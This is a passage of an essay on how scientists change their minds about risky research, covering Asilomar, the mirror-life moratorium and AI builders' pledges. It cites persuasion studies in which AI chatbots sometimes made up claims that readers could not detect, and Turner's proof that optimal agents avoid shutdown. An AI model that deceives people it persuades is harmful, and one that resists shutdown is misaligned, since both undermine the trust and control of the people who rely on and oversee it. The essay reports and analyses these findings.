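Watson began as one of the more cautious scientists. At a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, a Yale researcher said that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer. Watson replied that the dead might be people with no connection to the research. Berg recalled that Watson then banned cats and cat leukaemia viruses from Cold Spring Harbor, which he directed, and was "absolutely supportive" of the warning letter in 1974.

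By February 1975 Watson wanted the restrictions gone, and in 1978 he wrote *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. In a recollection recorded three decades later, he said that nobody should regulate a risk without a quantitative estimate of it, because the benefits were obvious. Nobody had such an estimate when he signed the letter either, and his rule would forbid precautions against any danger too new to have been measured.

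Berg suspected another reason. Watson was expanding tumour virus research at Cold Spring Harbor, and the proposed rules would have required expensive new laboratories. Berg thought Watson would never have admitted this motive, but may also have honestly concluded that the letter was a mistake. In *Initial feelings on Asilomar meeting, James Watson*, Watson says he was depressed because he couldn't see when his experiments would begin, and annoyed that people who worked on bacteria could start after two years while cancer virus researchers had to wait four. He turned out to be right about the bacteria, but he changed his mind before most of the evidence arrived.

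Berg changed his mind later and more gradually. Distillations reports that in March 1977 he told a television interviewer, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," but he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again. By about early 1978, he called the earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted" in *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation*. He cited more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, and tests in which altered bacteria failed to compete with ordinary ones.

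The timing of such statements was political. In September 1977, while Congress was considering bills to regulate the research, Berg (1977) sent Daniel Nathans, another of the eleven, four drafts of a public letter and remarked that it would be unnecessary if the bills failed. The following February, Nathans (1978) agreed that the time was right, since a new bill was on its way, but questioned whether one of the draft's scientific claims was true. Their letters show scientists choosing when to publish a belief, with no sign that they privately held a different one.

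In 1997 Berg said, "certainly our assessment of the potential risk was incorrect", but he still defended the pause. He thought it had earned the public's trust, headed off opponents who might have stopped the research, and given biologists time to learn safer habits. These are reasonable benefits, but the signatories had asked for the pause because of the possible danger, and the benefits would have followed whether or not the bacteria were dangerous. Berg had also led the effort, so he had a motive to find it worthwhile.

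### Evidence or self-interest

Biologists had plenty to gain from deciding that the work was safe. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with the technique. Shortly after the guidelines appeared that June, Stanford asked NIH to review its patent rules, according to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). Researchers were also competing for discoveries, and secure laboratories cost money.

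Curtiss is the best evidence that self-interest wasn't the only reason biologists changed their minds. He had halted his own experiments and wanted stricter limits than Berg's group did. After building the weakened strain, Curtiss (1977) concluded that K-12 experiments were harmless and argued for easing the rules. Specialists in infectious disease reached similar conclusions, though they had less to gain from gene splicing. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that biologists had since done "literally millions of experiments" without any documented hazard to public health.

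The return was therefore both correct and convenient. Self-interest probably explains why Watson moved so early and why others spoke up when bills were pending, but not why the bacteria proved harmless. It may also have affected which questions people kept asking, because few scientists had a reason to look for dangers beyond K-12. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who studied natural hybrids of SV40 and a common respiratory virus, did have one. He held out at Asilomar for stricter conditions, and Berg said in 1997 that Lewis was still concerned. The reassuring results did not address his worry, which was about viruses that could spread without any bacterium.

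Fredrickson warns against judging the conference by the harmless decades that followed, since the participants could not have known about them. Judged by what people knew at the time, the 1974 pause looks sensible. It covered a few kinds of experiment, lasted seven months and gave scientists time to think. The strict rules on tumour viruses are harder to defend, because they stayed in place until the end of 1978, although scientists could have run a test like Rowe and Martin's sooner.

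### What Asilomar left out

The organisers had decided to discuss only accidents. Cobb quotes Baltimore's opening remarks, in which he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. The plasmid working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left this out because some participants saw it as a question about the freedom of research. Berg offered a vaguer sentence saying that some experiments "should not be done at all" with the containment then available.

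Baltimore soon learned from a US arms control official that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered new weapons of this kind, and the treaty's members confirmed this in 1980. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, had launched a secret programme to use recombinant DNA to make weapons before the conference. Sakharov had expected Soviet leaders to exploit American restraint over the hydrogen bomb in much the same way. The compliance Berg and Singer describe could only have covered work that other scientists could see.

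Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent the conference an open letter. The signatories, who included bacterial geneticists, said molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants did not formally discuss the letter, and Brenner thought most people read it and threw it away.

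Berg and Singer reply that the organisers deliberately left out ethics because they had little time and because genetic engineering of people was still speculative. The second reason does little to justify leaving out biological weapons, which several countries had already built. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's real legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, which people still treat as a precedent to follow.

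Fredrickson summarises the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's complaint about who took part. Berg had chosen the participants, mostly from the leading laboratories in his own field. Krimsky suggested that the organisers could have sought nominations from infectious disease organisations and invited groups concerned with workers' health and the environment, though he admitted that they might then have lost control of the issue. More specialists in infection might have calmed the fears about K-12 sooner. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon biological weapons, was not there to press the question of misuse.

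## Biologists who stopped work on mirror life

The biologists at Asilomar drew up rules for experiments they could already do, whereas those who stopped work on mirror life did so at least a decade before anyone was likely to be able to make it. Some of them had wanted to make it and had received public money to start. In December 2024 they joined immunologists and ecologists in asking that nobody try to make it.

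### A bacterium made of reversed molecules

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands and cannot be turned to match. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Existing life could not evolve into one because it would have to reverse all its molecules at once, so somebody would have to build it in a laboratory.

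Chemists already make single mirror molecules, and drug companies are testing some as medicines. The body breaks them down slowly and the immune system mostly ignores them, so a dose lasts longer. In *Don't Make Mirror Life*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, explains why she once wanted whole mirror cells. The cells could make such drugs or act as drugs themselves, and the viruses that ruin industrial vats of bacteria could not infect them.

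Some enthusiasts thought the mismatch with ordinary life would also make mirror organisms safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026), the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life would not affect other organisms, so scientists could use it as a sandbox for experiments.

The opposite argument was already in print. In 1992, after chemists reported the first mirror protein, others at Purdue University pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that synthetic biologists did not seriously consider this because the organism seemed too far off. Bengio gave much the same reason for setting aside Russell's book.

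### Five years of private doubts

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia choosing ambitious ideas for the National Science Foundation, a US government funder. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. He also remembered that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. Adamala, who had recently started her laboratory, shared the first grant.

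The same year, Open Philanthropy, which also helped pay for the AI Impacts surveys, began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt had earlier developed a way to spread a genetic change through a whole wild population, then argued for limits on its use. He grew more worried about mirror life as he read more about immunity and what keeps bacteria in check.

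In February 2022 Esvelt described his argument to David Relman, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, over dinner near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't find a mistake, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, hoping that one of them would, but none did.

Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in Chicago, and a group that included Adamala. Through late 2023 and early 2024 they asked one expert after another to refute the hypothesis. Glass heard the case from Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy. At first Glass thought it couldn't be real, but he felt increasingly ill as they went through the arguments and counterarguments. He had spent much of the previous 20 years learning to build cells, and now saw that this work could help someone build a mirror cell.

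The group briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments before publishing. Working in private may have made it easier for people to change their minds, since nobody had to defend an old position in front of the whole field. It also meant the group chose who heard the argument first.

### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) presented the group's conclusions in *Science*, with a separate 299-page technical report. The paper's 38 authors, who included Adamala, Glass, Szostak and Church, wrote, "Most of us were initially skeptical that mirror bacteria could pose major risks."

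They set out how the harm could happen:

1. Some nutrients have no handedness, so a mirror bacterium could find food outside the laboratory.
2. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them.
3. Immune cells detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. They might fail to notice reversed ones, and might not go on to trigger antibodies.
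4. The bacteria could then multiply unchecked and kill the host. Because the failure would not depend on the species, they might infect people, animals and plants.
5. Outside the body, viruses could not infect them, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not work. They could persist in soil and water and infect new hosts repeatedly.

The evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Szostak said he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist the ordinary viruses that kill bacteria. The prediction that immune systems would fail against mirror bacteria is inferred from experiments on single mirror molecules, because no mirror cell exists to test in animals. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024) states only that a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing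 a substantial fraction of plant and animal species could not be ruled out.

Their recommendation holds even if the worst case is unlikely. If each of four uncertain steps has an even chance, given the ones before, the chance of all four is about 6%. They argued that mirror bacteria had small benefits and that chemists could make mirror drugs in other ways. If so, even 6% is far too high. Adamala would bet that ordinary life would find a way to cope. She expects that a mirror organism would spread slowly, "the most boring pandemic you can imagine", but she doesn't want to test that.

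The authors therefore asked funders not to support any attempt to create mirror bacteria, even weakened ones. Biological containment had reassured people at Asilomar, but the authors thought someone could remove the safeguards from an existing mirror bacterium comparatively easily. They also wanted to stop people making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but proposed no new limits on other mirror molecules or on most research into building ordinary cells.

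### What did the persuading

By her own account, Adamala already knew that mirror molecules evade the immune system, and that was why she wanted mirror cells. She did not understand what normally stops an organism from growing out of control until she learned it from ecologists and immunologists. Immune evasion then looked like the main danger of mirror life. Her account differs from that of Nathan Labenz, who interviewed her and says in his introduction that data showing the evasion were particularly important to her.

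She calls the change gradual. She had hoped that engineers could build in safeguards, and says she was perhaps "trying not to think too hard about the possible downsides" because the applications excited her. Her account resembles Bengio's description of looking the other way, and it is probably sincere because it is unflattering.

Specialists from other fields did not immediately recognise the danger. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Ornes that he was not worried at first. Mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he saw no reason why a mirrored one should matter. His objection was a good one, but it failed on a point within his own expertise. When he looked more closely, he saw that the cells that must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies also depend on handedness.

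Hand's experience also suggests why it mattered to write out the chain of steps. Readers of the short 1992 warning had to work out the biology themselves. With the steps written out in detail, an immunologist could challenge the one about immunity and an ecologist the one about predators.

Adamala and Relman both stress that nobody could refute the argument. How much this should count depends on how likely the experts were to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% belief that the danger is real, and assumes that experts can't refute a sound argument. If the experts would have spotted a flaw in an unsound one 80% of the time, their failure should raise the belief to about 36%:

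0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

If they would have spotted it only 30% of the time, because the decisive experiment can't be done, the figure is about 14%. Immunologists know much about how the body detects bacteria, so their silence on that point is some evidence. They know less about how a new kind of organism would fare in soil.

The author list can't show how often the argument fails to persuade, because the people it persuaded became the authors. Adamala said nobody who joined and reviewed the evidence left in disagreement, but added that perhaps the group had only approached people it knew would be reasonable.

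These scientists gave up mirror cells but kept their careers. Adamala still builds ordinary synthetic cells. Michael Kay, a co-author, is a biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, and his employer, the University of Utah, still describes mirror bacteria as a possible boon to drug development. The recommendations protected research on both ordinary synthetic cells and mirror-image molecules. Stanley Cohen complained in 1974 that Berg's group would restrict his field and spare its own, and a critic could make a similar complaint here. But the scientists did give up the project that several of them had most wanted to do.

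### Objections and replies

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror DNA and proteins, published the fullest dissent in *Nature*. Zhu (2025) agrees that nobody should create anything of either handedness that could endanger health or the environment, but he objects to restricting basic research decades in advance. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium has hundreds to thousands of different components. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its separate parts. He argues that the warning's logic would also require governments to restrict research in chemistry, physics and computer science.

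Adamala thinks the best counterargument she has heard is that mirror cells are still far off. She replies that the field was trying to make them and that most people in it expected to succeed within a decade or two. If she and her colleagues had quietly stopped, others would have found the idea as appealing as they once did.

Zhu proposes waiting for a checkpoint, the first ordinary cell that scientists build from separate parts and that can reproduce. Making a mirror version would be much harder, so he thinks governments would still have time to act. That depends on how quickly they can agree. After the 1974 recombinant DNA letter, NIH took almost two years to issue guidelines for the United States alone, and they covered only research that NIH funded.

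Zhu and others also question the biology. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, which natural organisms make in both left- and right-handed forms. The immune system can recognise either kind, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger response than a single mirror protein does. This is a gap in Adamala's reasoning that a cell made of parts the immune system can't see will itself go unseen. But the case she and her colleagues make requires only that immune defences be badly weakened, and they argue that even a bacterium with few hosts could do irreversible harm. Both sides want more experiments on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, which can be done without building a mirror organism.

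Biologists in the 1970s could test the risk directly, as Rowe and Martin did when they gave mice the altered bacteria. An equivalent test for mirror life would require making it, which the biologists who stopped work on it want nobody to do, so doubt about the risk may last much longer than it did after Asilomar.

Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He ranks the danger about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Adamala agrees that mirror bacteria would be underdogs and compares them to a slug, but she fears that a slow organism with no predators would keep going. Ellington still wants scientists to study the question because he thinks too much is unknown to assess the risk properly.

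### Meetings, funders and official advice

At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed an entreaty against creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* (2025) reports on a September meeting in Manchester where experts debated the risks and benefits. In the wider debate, drug company founder Sven Klussmann said it was too early to panic or to restrict research, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

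Glass has said that pretty much everybody agrees mirror life would be bad. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports more uncertainty. At a workshop that October, organisers asked 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and policy staff how risky it would be to create mirror life. The most common answer, at 36%, was "don't know". Another 27% chose "moderately risky", 18% "very risky" and 16% "extremely risky", while 3% thought the risk slight. People can reasonably oppose making mirror life without knowing how dangerous it is, which may be why opposition spread faster than certainty about the danger.

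Within about a year, UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to them. Several other American funders took similar positions, while UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identified mirror genomes and full sets of mirror proteins as possible key steps towards a mirror organism.

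In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and let more people attempt it (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The United Nations University's summary of their brief describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall, who were not among the 38 authors, applied a method they had developed for judging risky experiments on infectious agents. They concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits. Their paper is a useful second opinion, though anyone who assesses the question has to use much the same small body of evidence.

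As of July 2026, Ireland knew of no group trying to make a mirror organism, and experts still expected the technical work to take 10 to 30 years. Most of the measures are recommendations or conditions on grants, so they would not stop a laboratory that funds its own work.

### Why agreement was easier than it would be for AI

Adamala herself compared mirror life with AI in 2025. She said scientists can still decide not to make mirror life because it doesn't exist yet, whereas AI is "out of the box already". She relies on ChatGPT to write her code and would not want to give it up. Labenz thought she was only partly right. He compared today's AI systems to mirror molecules, which are useful and fairly safe, and said the equivalent of mirror life would be an AI that pursues its own goals and can support itself outside its developers' control. Adamala thought this distinction made intuitive sense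 but expected the line to be much harder to draw for AI.

Labenz's comparison makes the AI case look more like the biologists', since people could object to one kind of system and keep the rest. But a mirror genome is a specific thing that a regulator can name, whereas an AI system can become more independent gradually, and each improvement may also make it a better product.

AI builders also have much less time. Biologists expected to have decades, while some AI company staff were debating in July 2026 whether they had two years or four. Because the danger was far off, the biologists could consult other specialists for almost three years after Esvelt's dinner with Relman. But its distance had also helped them ignore the problem since 1992, so having time was not enough to make them address it.

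The clearest difference from AI is money. No company was selling mirror life, and Adamala said "no one lost billions of dollars on it". She thought it would be much harder to persuade people to regulate a technology that was already making them money. AI companies earn money from the systems in question and fear falling behind competitors.

Mirror biology has a smaller version of this problem. Scientists mostly agree that nobody should make a mirror organism, which nobody profits from, but they disagree about making a mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Adamala and others would stop before the ribosome because they think the path from there to a living mirror cell would be fairly direct. Zhu has been working towards a simplified one since 2016 and expects it to speed up drug discovery. Glass worries about what might come later, and in Noema's *The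 Doomsday Organism* he imagines a drug company asking the public to trust its promise that its mirror organism is completely safe.

The scientists could also tell colleagues that they would lose little by giving up mirror life, because chemists can make most useful mirror molecules without a living cell. AI builders have no equally good substitute so far. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to develop one called Scientist AI, which would have no goals, but it has yet to show that the system can match ordinary models.

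Adamala advised people worried about AI to use "carrot rather than a stick". Her group had considered going straight to governments and frightening them into regulation, but decided that rules would not work unless researchers believed in them. She told Labenz that she might be naive, since she had done this only once, in a friendly field.

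## Whether changes of mind last and lead to action

The biologists who gave up work on mirror life have kept to that decision since 2024, but this has been easy because nobody can make mirror life yet. An AI builder who becomes worried still goes to work on a product that earns money, often beside colleagues who are less worried. Experiments on persuasion show how long such a change of mind is likely to last, and what worried builders and their companies did afterwards shows whether it changes how people act.

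### How fast persuasion fades

To measure how long persuasion lasts, researchers give an argument to a random half of a group, ask everyone's opinion right afterwards, and ask again later. If the two halves are 10 points apart on the first day and 5 points apart a month later, half the effect remains.

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, did this with 18 experiments on political opinion, most of which used short texts. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five newspaper opinion pieces. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a political position. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), American Democrats spent five minutes with a bot that explained how Republicans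 think about environmental policy.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters and a team of professional canvassers, in text conversations about British policy. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again.

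| What people received | Source | Time until the later check | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot explaining the other party | *Synthetic Contact with AI* | 1 week | 21% |
| Mostly short texts | Coppock | 10 days | About half |
| Newspaper opinion piece | Coppock and colleagues | 1 month | About half |
| Political conversation with AI | *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36–42% |
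| Political conversation with AI | Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 14% (12.9 points fell to 1.9) |
| Political conversation with a person | Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 5% (7.3 points fell to 0.4) |

Repeating a message makes its effect last longer, but only for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of 2,588 people, found that 83% of the effect of three climate messages remained after a week, compared with 32% for a single message. After eight weeks the advantage had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested more gradual persuasion. Some of its 3,160 participants had a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and after eight weeks this had little effect on their views.

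Educated readers can be persuaded. The Cato Institute, where two of the researchers on the opinion-piece study worked, reports that the share of "elite" readers who agreed with a piece rose by an average of 12 percentage points.

Coppock explains why some effects last longer by modeling an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. Suppose a builder's support for slowing down AI is 0.5 × (safety) + 0.2 × (the harm to science). A message that only emphasizes safety might raise the first weight to 0.8 for a few days. A message with new information adds a third term. Coppock predicted that the added term would outlast the raised weight, and his experiments supported this.

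New information doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, however. The AI models in Hackenburg's experiments beat coached debaters by making more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation, but most of their effect still disappeared. When the team held an AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up. Feeling strongly moved by a conversation is therefore weak evidence to a builder that the argument was right.

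### Conversations with longer effects

In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published a field experiment on prejudice against transgender people in Miami. Fifty-six canvassers went door to door, and 501 voters took part. Half had a conversation of about ten minutes in which the canvasser asked for their views and then asked them to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. The other half talked about recycling. The first group became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a rating scale, more than Americans' average warming towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The difference remained three months later, when 385 people answered the last survey. Participants also saw an attack advertisement against a law protecting transgender people. It lowered support for the law in both groups, but only temporarily, while the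 effect of the conversation lasted.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model then answered that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that chatted about something else, and 12.3 points more in a second study. In the first study, the effect had not faded significantly after ten days or two months. About 14% of participants missed the follow-up, but if all of them had gone back to their old belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

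*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued a warning about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026 with 2,094 participants, about 100 fewer than before. They say the direction and substantive size of the results did not change. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who had commented on the original work, has reproduced its results in two experiments with his students, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main finding looks sound, though nobody has reported whether the effect lasts beyond two months.

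In both experiments, people began by explaining their own view, and the rest of the conversation addressed it. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result. Some of its 400 participants had a reflective conversation with an AI, and their gain in humility (readiness to accept that they might be wrong) was as large two weeks later as on the first day.

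But Hackenburg's participants also had two-way conversations, and most of that effect faded. One plausible reason is that people keep hearing opposing arguments on political issues, whereas someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may hear no new arguments for it. AI builders are more like Hackenburg's participants, because colleagues who dismiss the danger can answer a worrying argument the next day, and staff who socialise with worried people will hear the argument repeatedly.

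No controlled experiment on beliefs about AI risk appears to have included a follow-up weeks or months later, whether its participants were builders or members of the public. Among studies of builders, Field's came closest. He randomly assigned his 111 respondents to read one of four passages, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* journalist whose article avoided the subject of extinction. But fewer than 30 people read each passage, and he asked for their reactions only in the same sitting. Gates's interviews, in which 51% of participants reported a lasting effect, had no control group.

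Kestin and Soares measured an average rise of 6.4 points in the Harvard audience. If that rise faded as changes in political opinion do, it would shrink to about 3 points after a month and about 1 point after ten months. It might last longer among people who were hearing the arguments for the first time.

Effects on behaviour may fade too. Hackenburg's team also let people give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. When the team gave people a new chance to donate four and a half months later, it detected neither effect.

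### Two statements in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

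Sam Altman signed only the second. He had criticised the first for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", though Fortune (2023) noted that the second, at 22 words, contained hardly any more. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed the second, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists each signatory's post at the time, so we can track what they did afterwards.

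| Signatory | Post when signing | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (pause letter) | Chief executive, Tesla | Founded the AI company xAI in 2023 |
| Emad Mostaque (both) | Chief executive, Stability AI | Went on releasing image models; resigned in March 2024 to work on decentralised AI |
| Sam Altman (extinction statement) | Chief executive, OpenAI | Released a series of more capable models, up to GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |
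| Demis Hassabis (extinction statement) | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Launched the Gemini models from December 2023 |
| Dario Amodei (extinction statement) | Chief executive, Anthropic | Released a series of more capable models; called for the industry to slow down in September 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman (extinction statement) | Chief executive, Inflection AI | Moved to Microsoft in 2024 and set up a superintelligence team there in 2025 |
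| Ilya Sutskever (extinction statement) | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence |
| John Schulman (extinction statement) | Co-founder, OpenAI | Moved to Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, then to Thinking Machines in 2025 |

All eight went on building AI. This is consistent with the extinction statement that seven of them signed, which called for making the risk a priority but did not mention stopping. Several have also kept repeating the warning. Two years after signing, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

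Musk's actions are harder to reconcile with his signature. He had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter appeared. In June he told a conference in Paris that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to say so for the record, according to Fortune (2023). The next month he said he would still pause AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so xAI would build an AI instead. xAI did put a major project, its planned office-work agent, on hold in March 2026, but reportedly because engineers were leaving. The project's leader had left within weeks of taking over, according to Fortune (2026). WIRED reports that safety groups wrote a letter criticising the company's record and warning investors about it.

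Altman changed his public position on regulation. In May 2023 he asked a Senate committee for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. He had not announced a lower estimate of the danger in between, but competition had grown, above all from China.

By 2026 the request was milder. Several of Anthropic's co-founders signed *Pacing the Frontier* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

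### Company pledges

Companies made a series of safety promises in the months after the two statements, and enough time has passed to check them.

| Pledge | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years | Dropped. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it |
| Seven companies to the White House, July 2023: test models before release, protect the trained models from theft, report abilities and limits | Partly kept |
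| Anthropic, September 2023: pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | Changed. A February 2026 revision removed the promise to stop regardless of what rivals did |
| OpenAI, December 2023: stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk until safeguards were in place | Changed in 2025, then applied in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some training |
| Sixteen companies in Seoul, May 2024: publish safety policies by February 2025 | Kept late by xAI, which published a draft in February and a final version in August |

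People who knew OpenAI's superintelligence team said it received far less computing power than the company had promised. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had become a lower priority than products.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, which seven companies had made first and others had joined later. The average score was 53% overall, and only 17% for protecting trained models from theft. They based the scores on what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its models well but didn't disclose it would have scored badly. OpenAI scored 83% overall, which shows that a company could disclose much more than average.

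Anthropic's 2023 pledge was the closest any company came to promising to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the revision by saying that stopping training while competitors went ahead would help nobody. OpenAI had added a similar exception in 2025, which let it relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them. Companies have mostly kept promises to publish or test something, though with delays, but they have added exceptions to most promises that would mean giving up ground to a rival. The two-week pause in 2026 is the main example of a company keeping a promise of that second kind.

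### Researchers who became less worried

Some AI researchers have moved in the opposite direction to Hinton and Bengio. Alex Turner is the most interesting of them because he had helped build the case for danger. In 2021 he and his co-authors formalized the argument about instrumental incentives by proving that, in a wide class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open, which includes avoiding shutdown.

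Turner later decided that people were drawing the wrong lesson from the theorem, which describes an agent that pursues its goal perfectly. Engineers who train a network with rewards use them to adjust its connections, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward. The resulting system may want something other than reward, or nothing in particular. In a March 2024 essay, he argued that many standard arguments for extinction from AI were wrong, though he still worried about people deliberately turning AI models into autonomous agents.

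Companies then built such agents, and in June 2026 Turner left Google DeepMind over concerns like Jacob Coxon's. He could have done so without taking back anything he wrote in 2024, because he had rejected one route to disaster but not another. A single p(doom) would not have shown that distinction.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argued in October 2023 that putting human values into a form a machine could use had turned out easier than earlier theorists expected. GPT-4 could already judge whether an action was acceptable about as well as a reasonable person. His critics answered that they had always expected an intelligent machine to understand human values, and had doubted only that it would care about them. Barnett replied that if a system can state human values reliably, engineers can use its judgments to train other systems. That is an advantage,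 though it doesn't show that the training will work.

In April 2025 Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. This gave Barnett a financial interest in the danger being small, but he had published his argument 18 months earlier, so the company can't have been his original reason for it. Self-interest is harder to rule out in James Watson's reversal on recombinant DNA, because his plans for tumour virus research were already under way. Barnett has also argued that delaying AI would lead to deaths, since faster medical progress could save people alive today. Someone could accept this argument without lowering their estimate of the risk.

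Erdil is a weaker example of a reversal because it isn't clear that he was ever very worried, and his best-known arguments are about how fast AI will advance. In 2025 he expected full automation to take about two more decades. He doubted that AI systems could set off an explosion in research by themselves, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. If chips are the limit, a million extra artificial researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Many forecasts of AI abilities have since turned out too low, which weakens his timeline more than his argument about chips.

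Turner and Barnett changed their minds about how AI systems acquire goals, whereas Bengio and Hinton changed theirs mainly about how soon the systems would arrive. Both changes could be correct. Evidence clearly contributed to both, and self-interest may have helped Barnett keep his view. There is no good public example of someone who stopped worrying out of fatigue, but tired people are more likely to stop discussing the risk than to write about why they stopped worrying.

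### Why worried builders keep building

Builders more often stay worried and keep working than reverse their position. Gates found something similar on a small scale: 15% of the people who replied reported a new action. Company staff usually give one of three reasons for staying.

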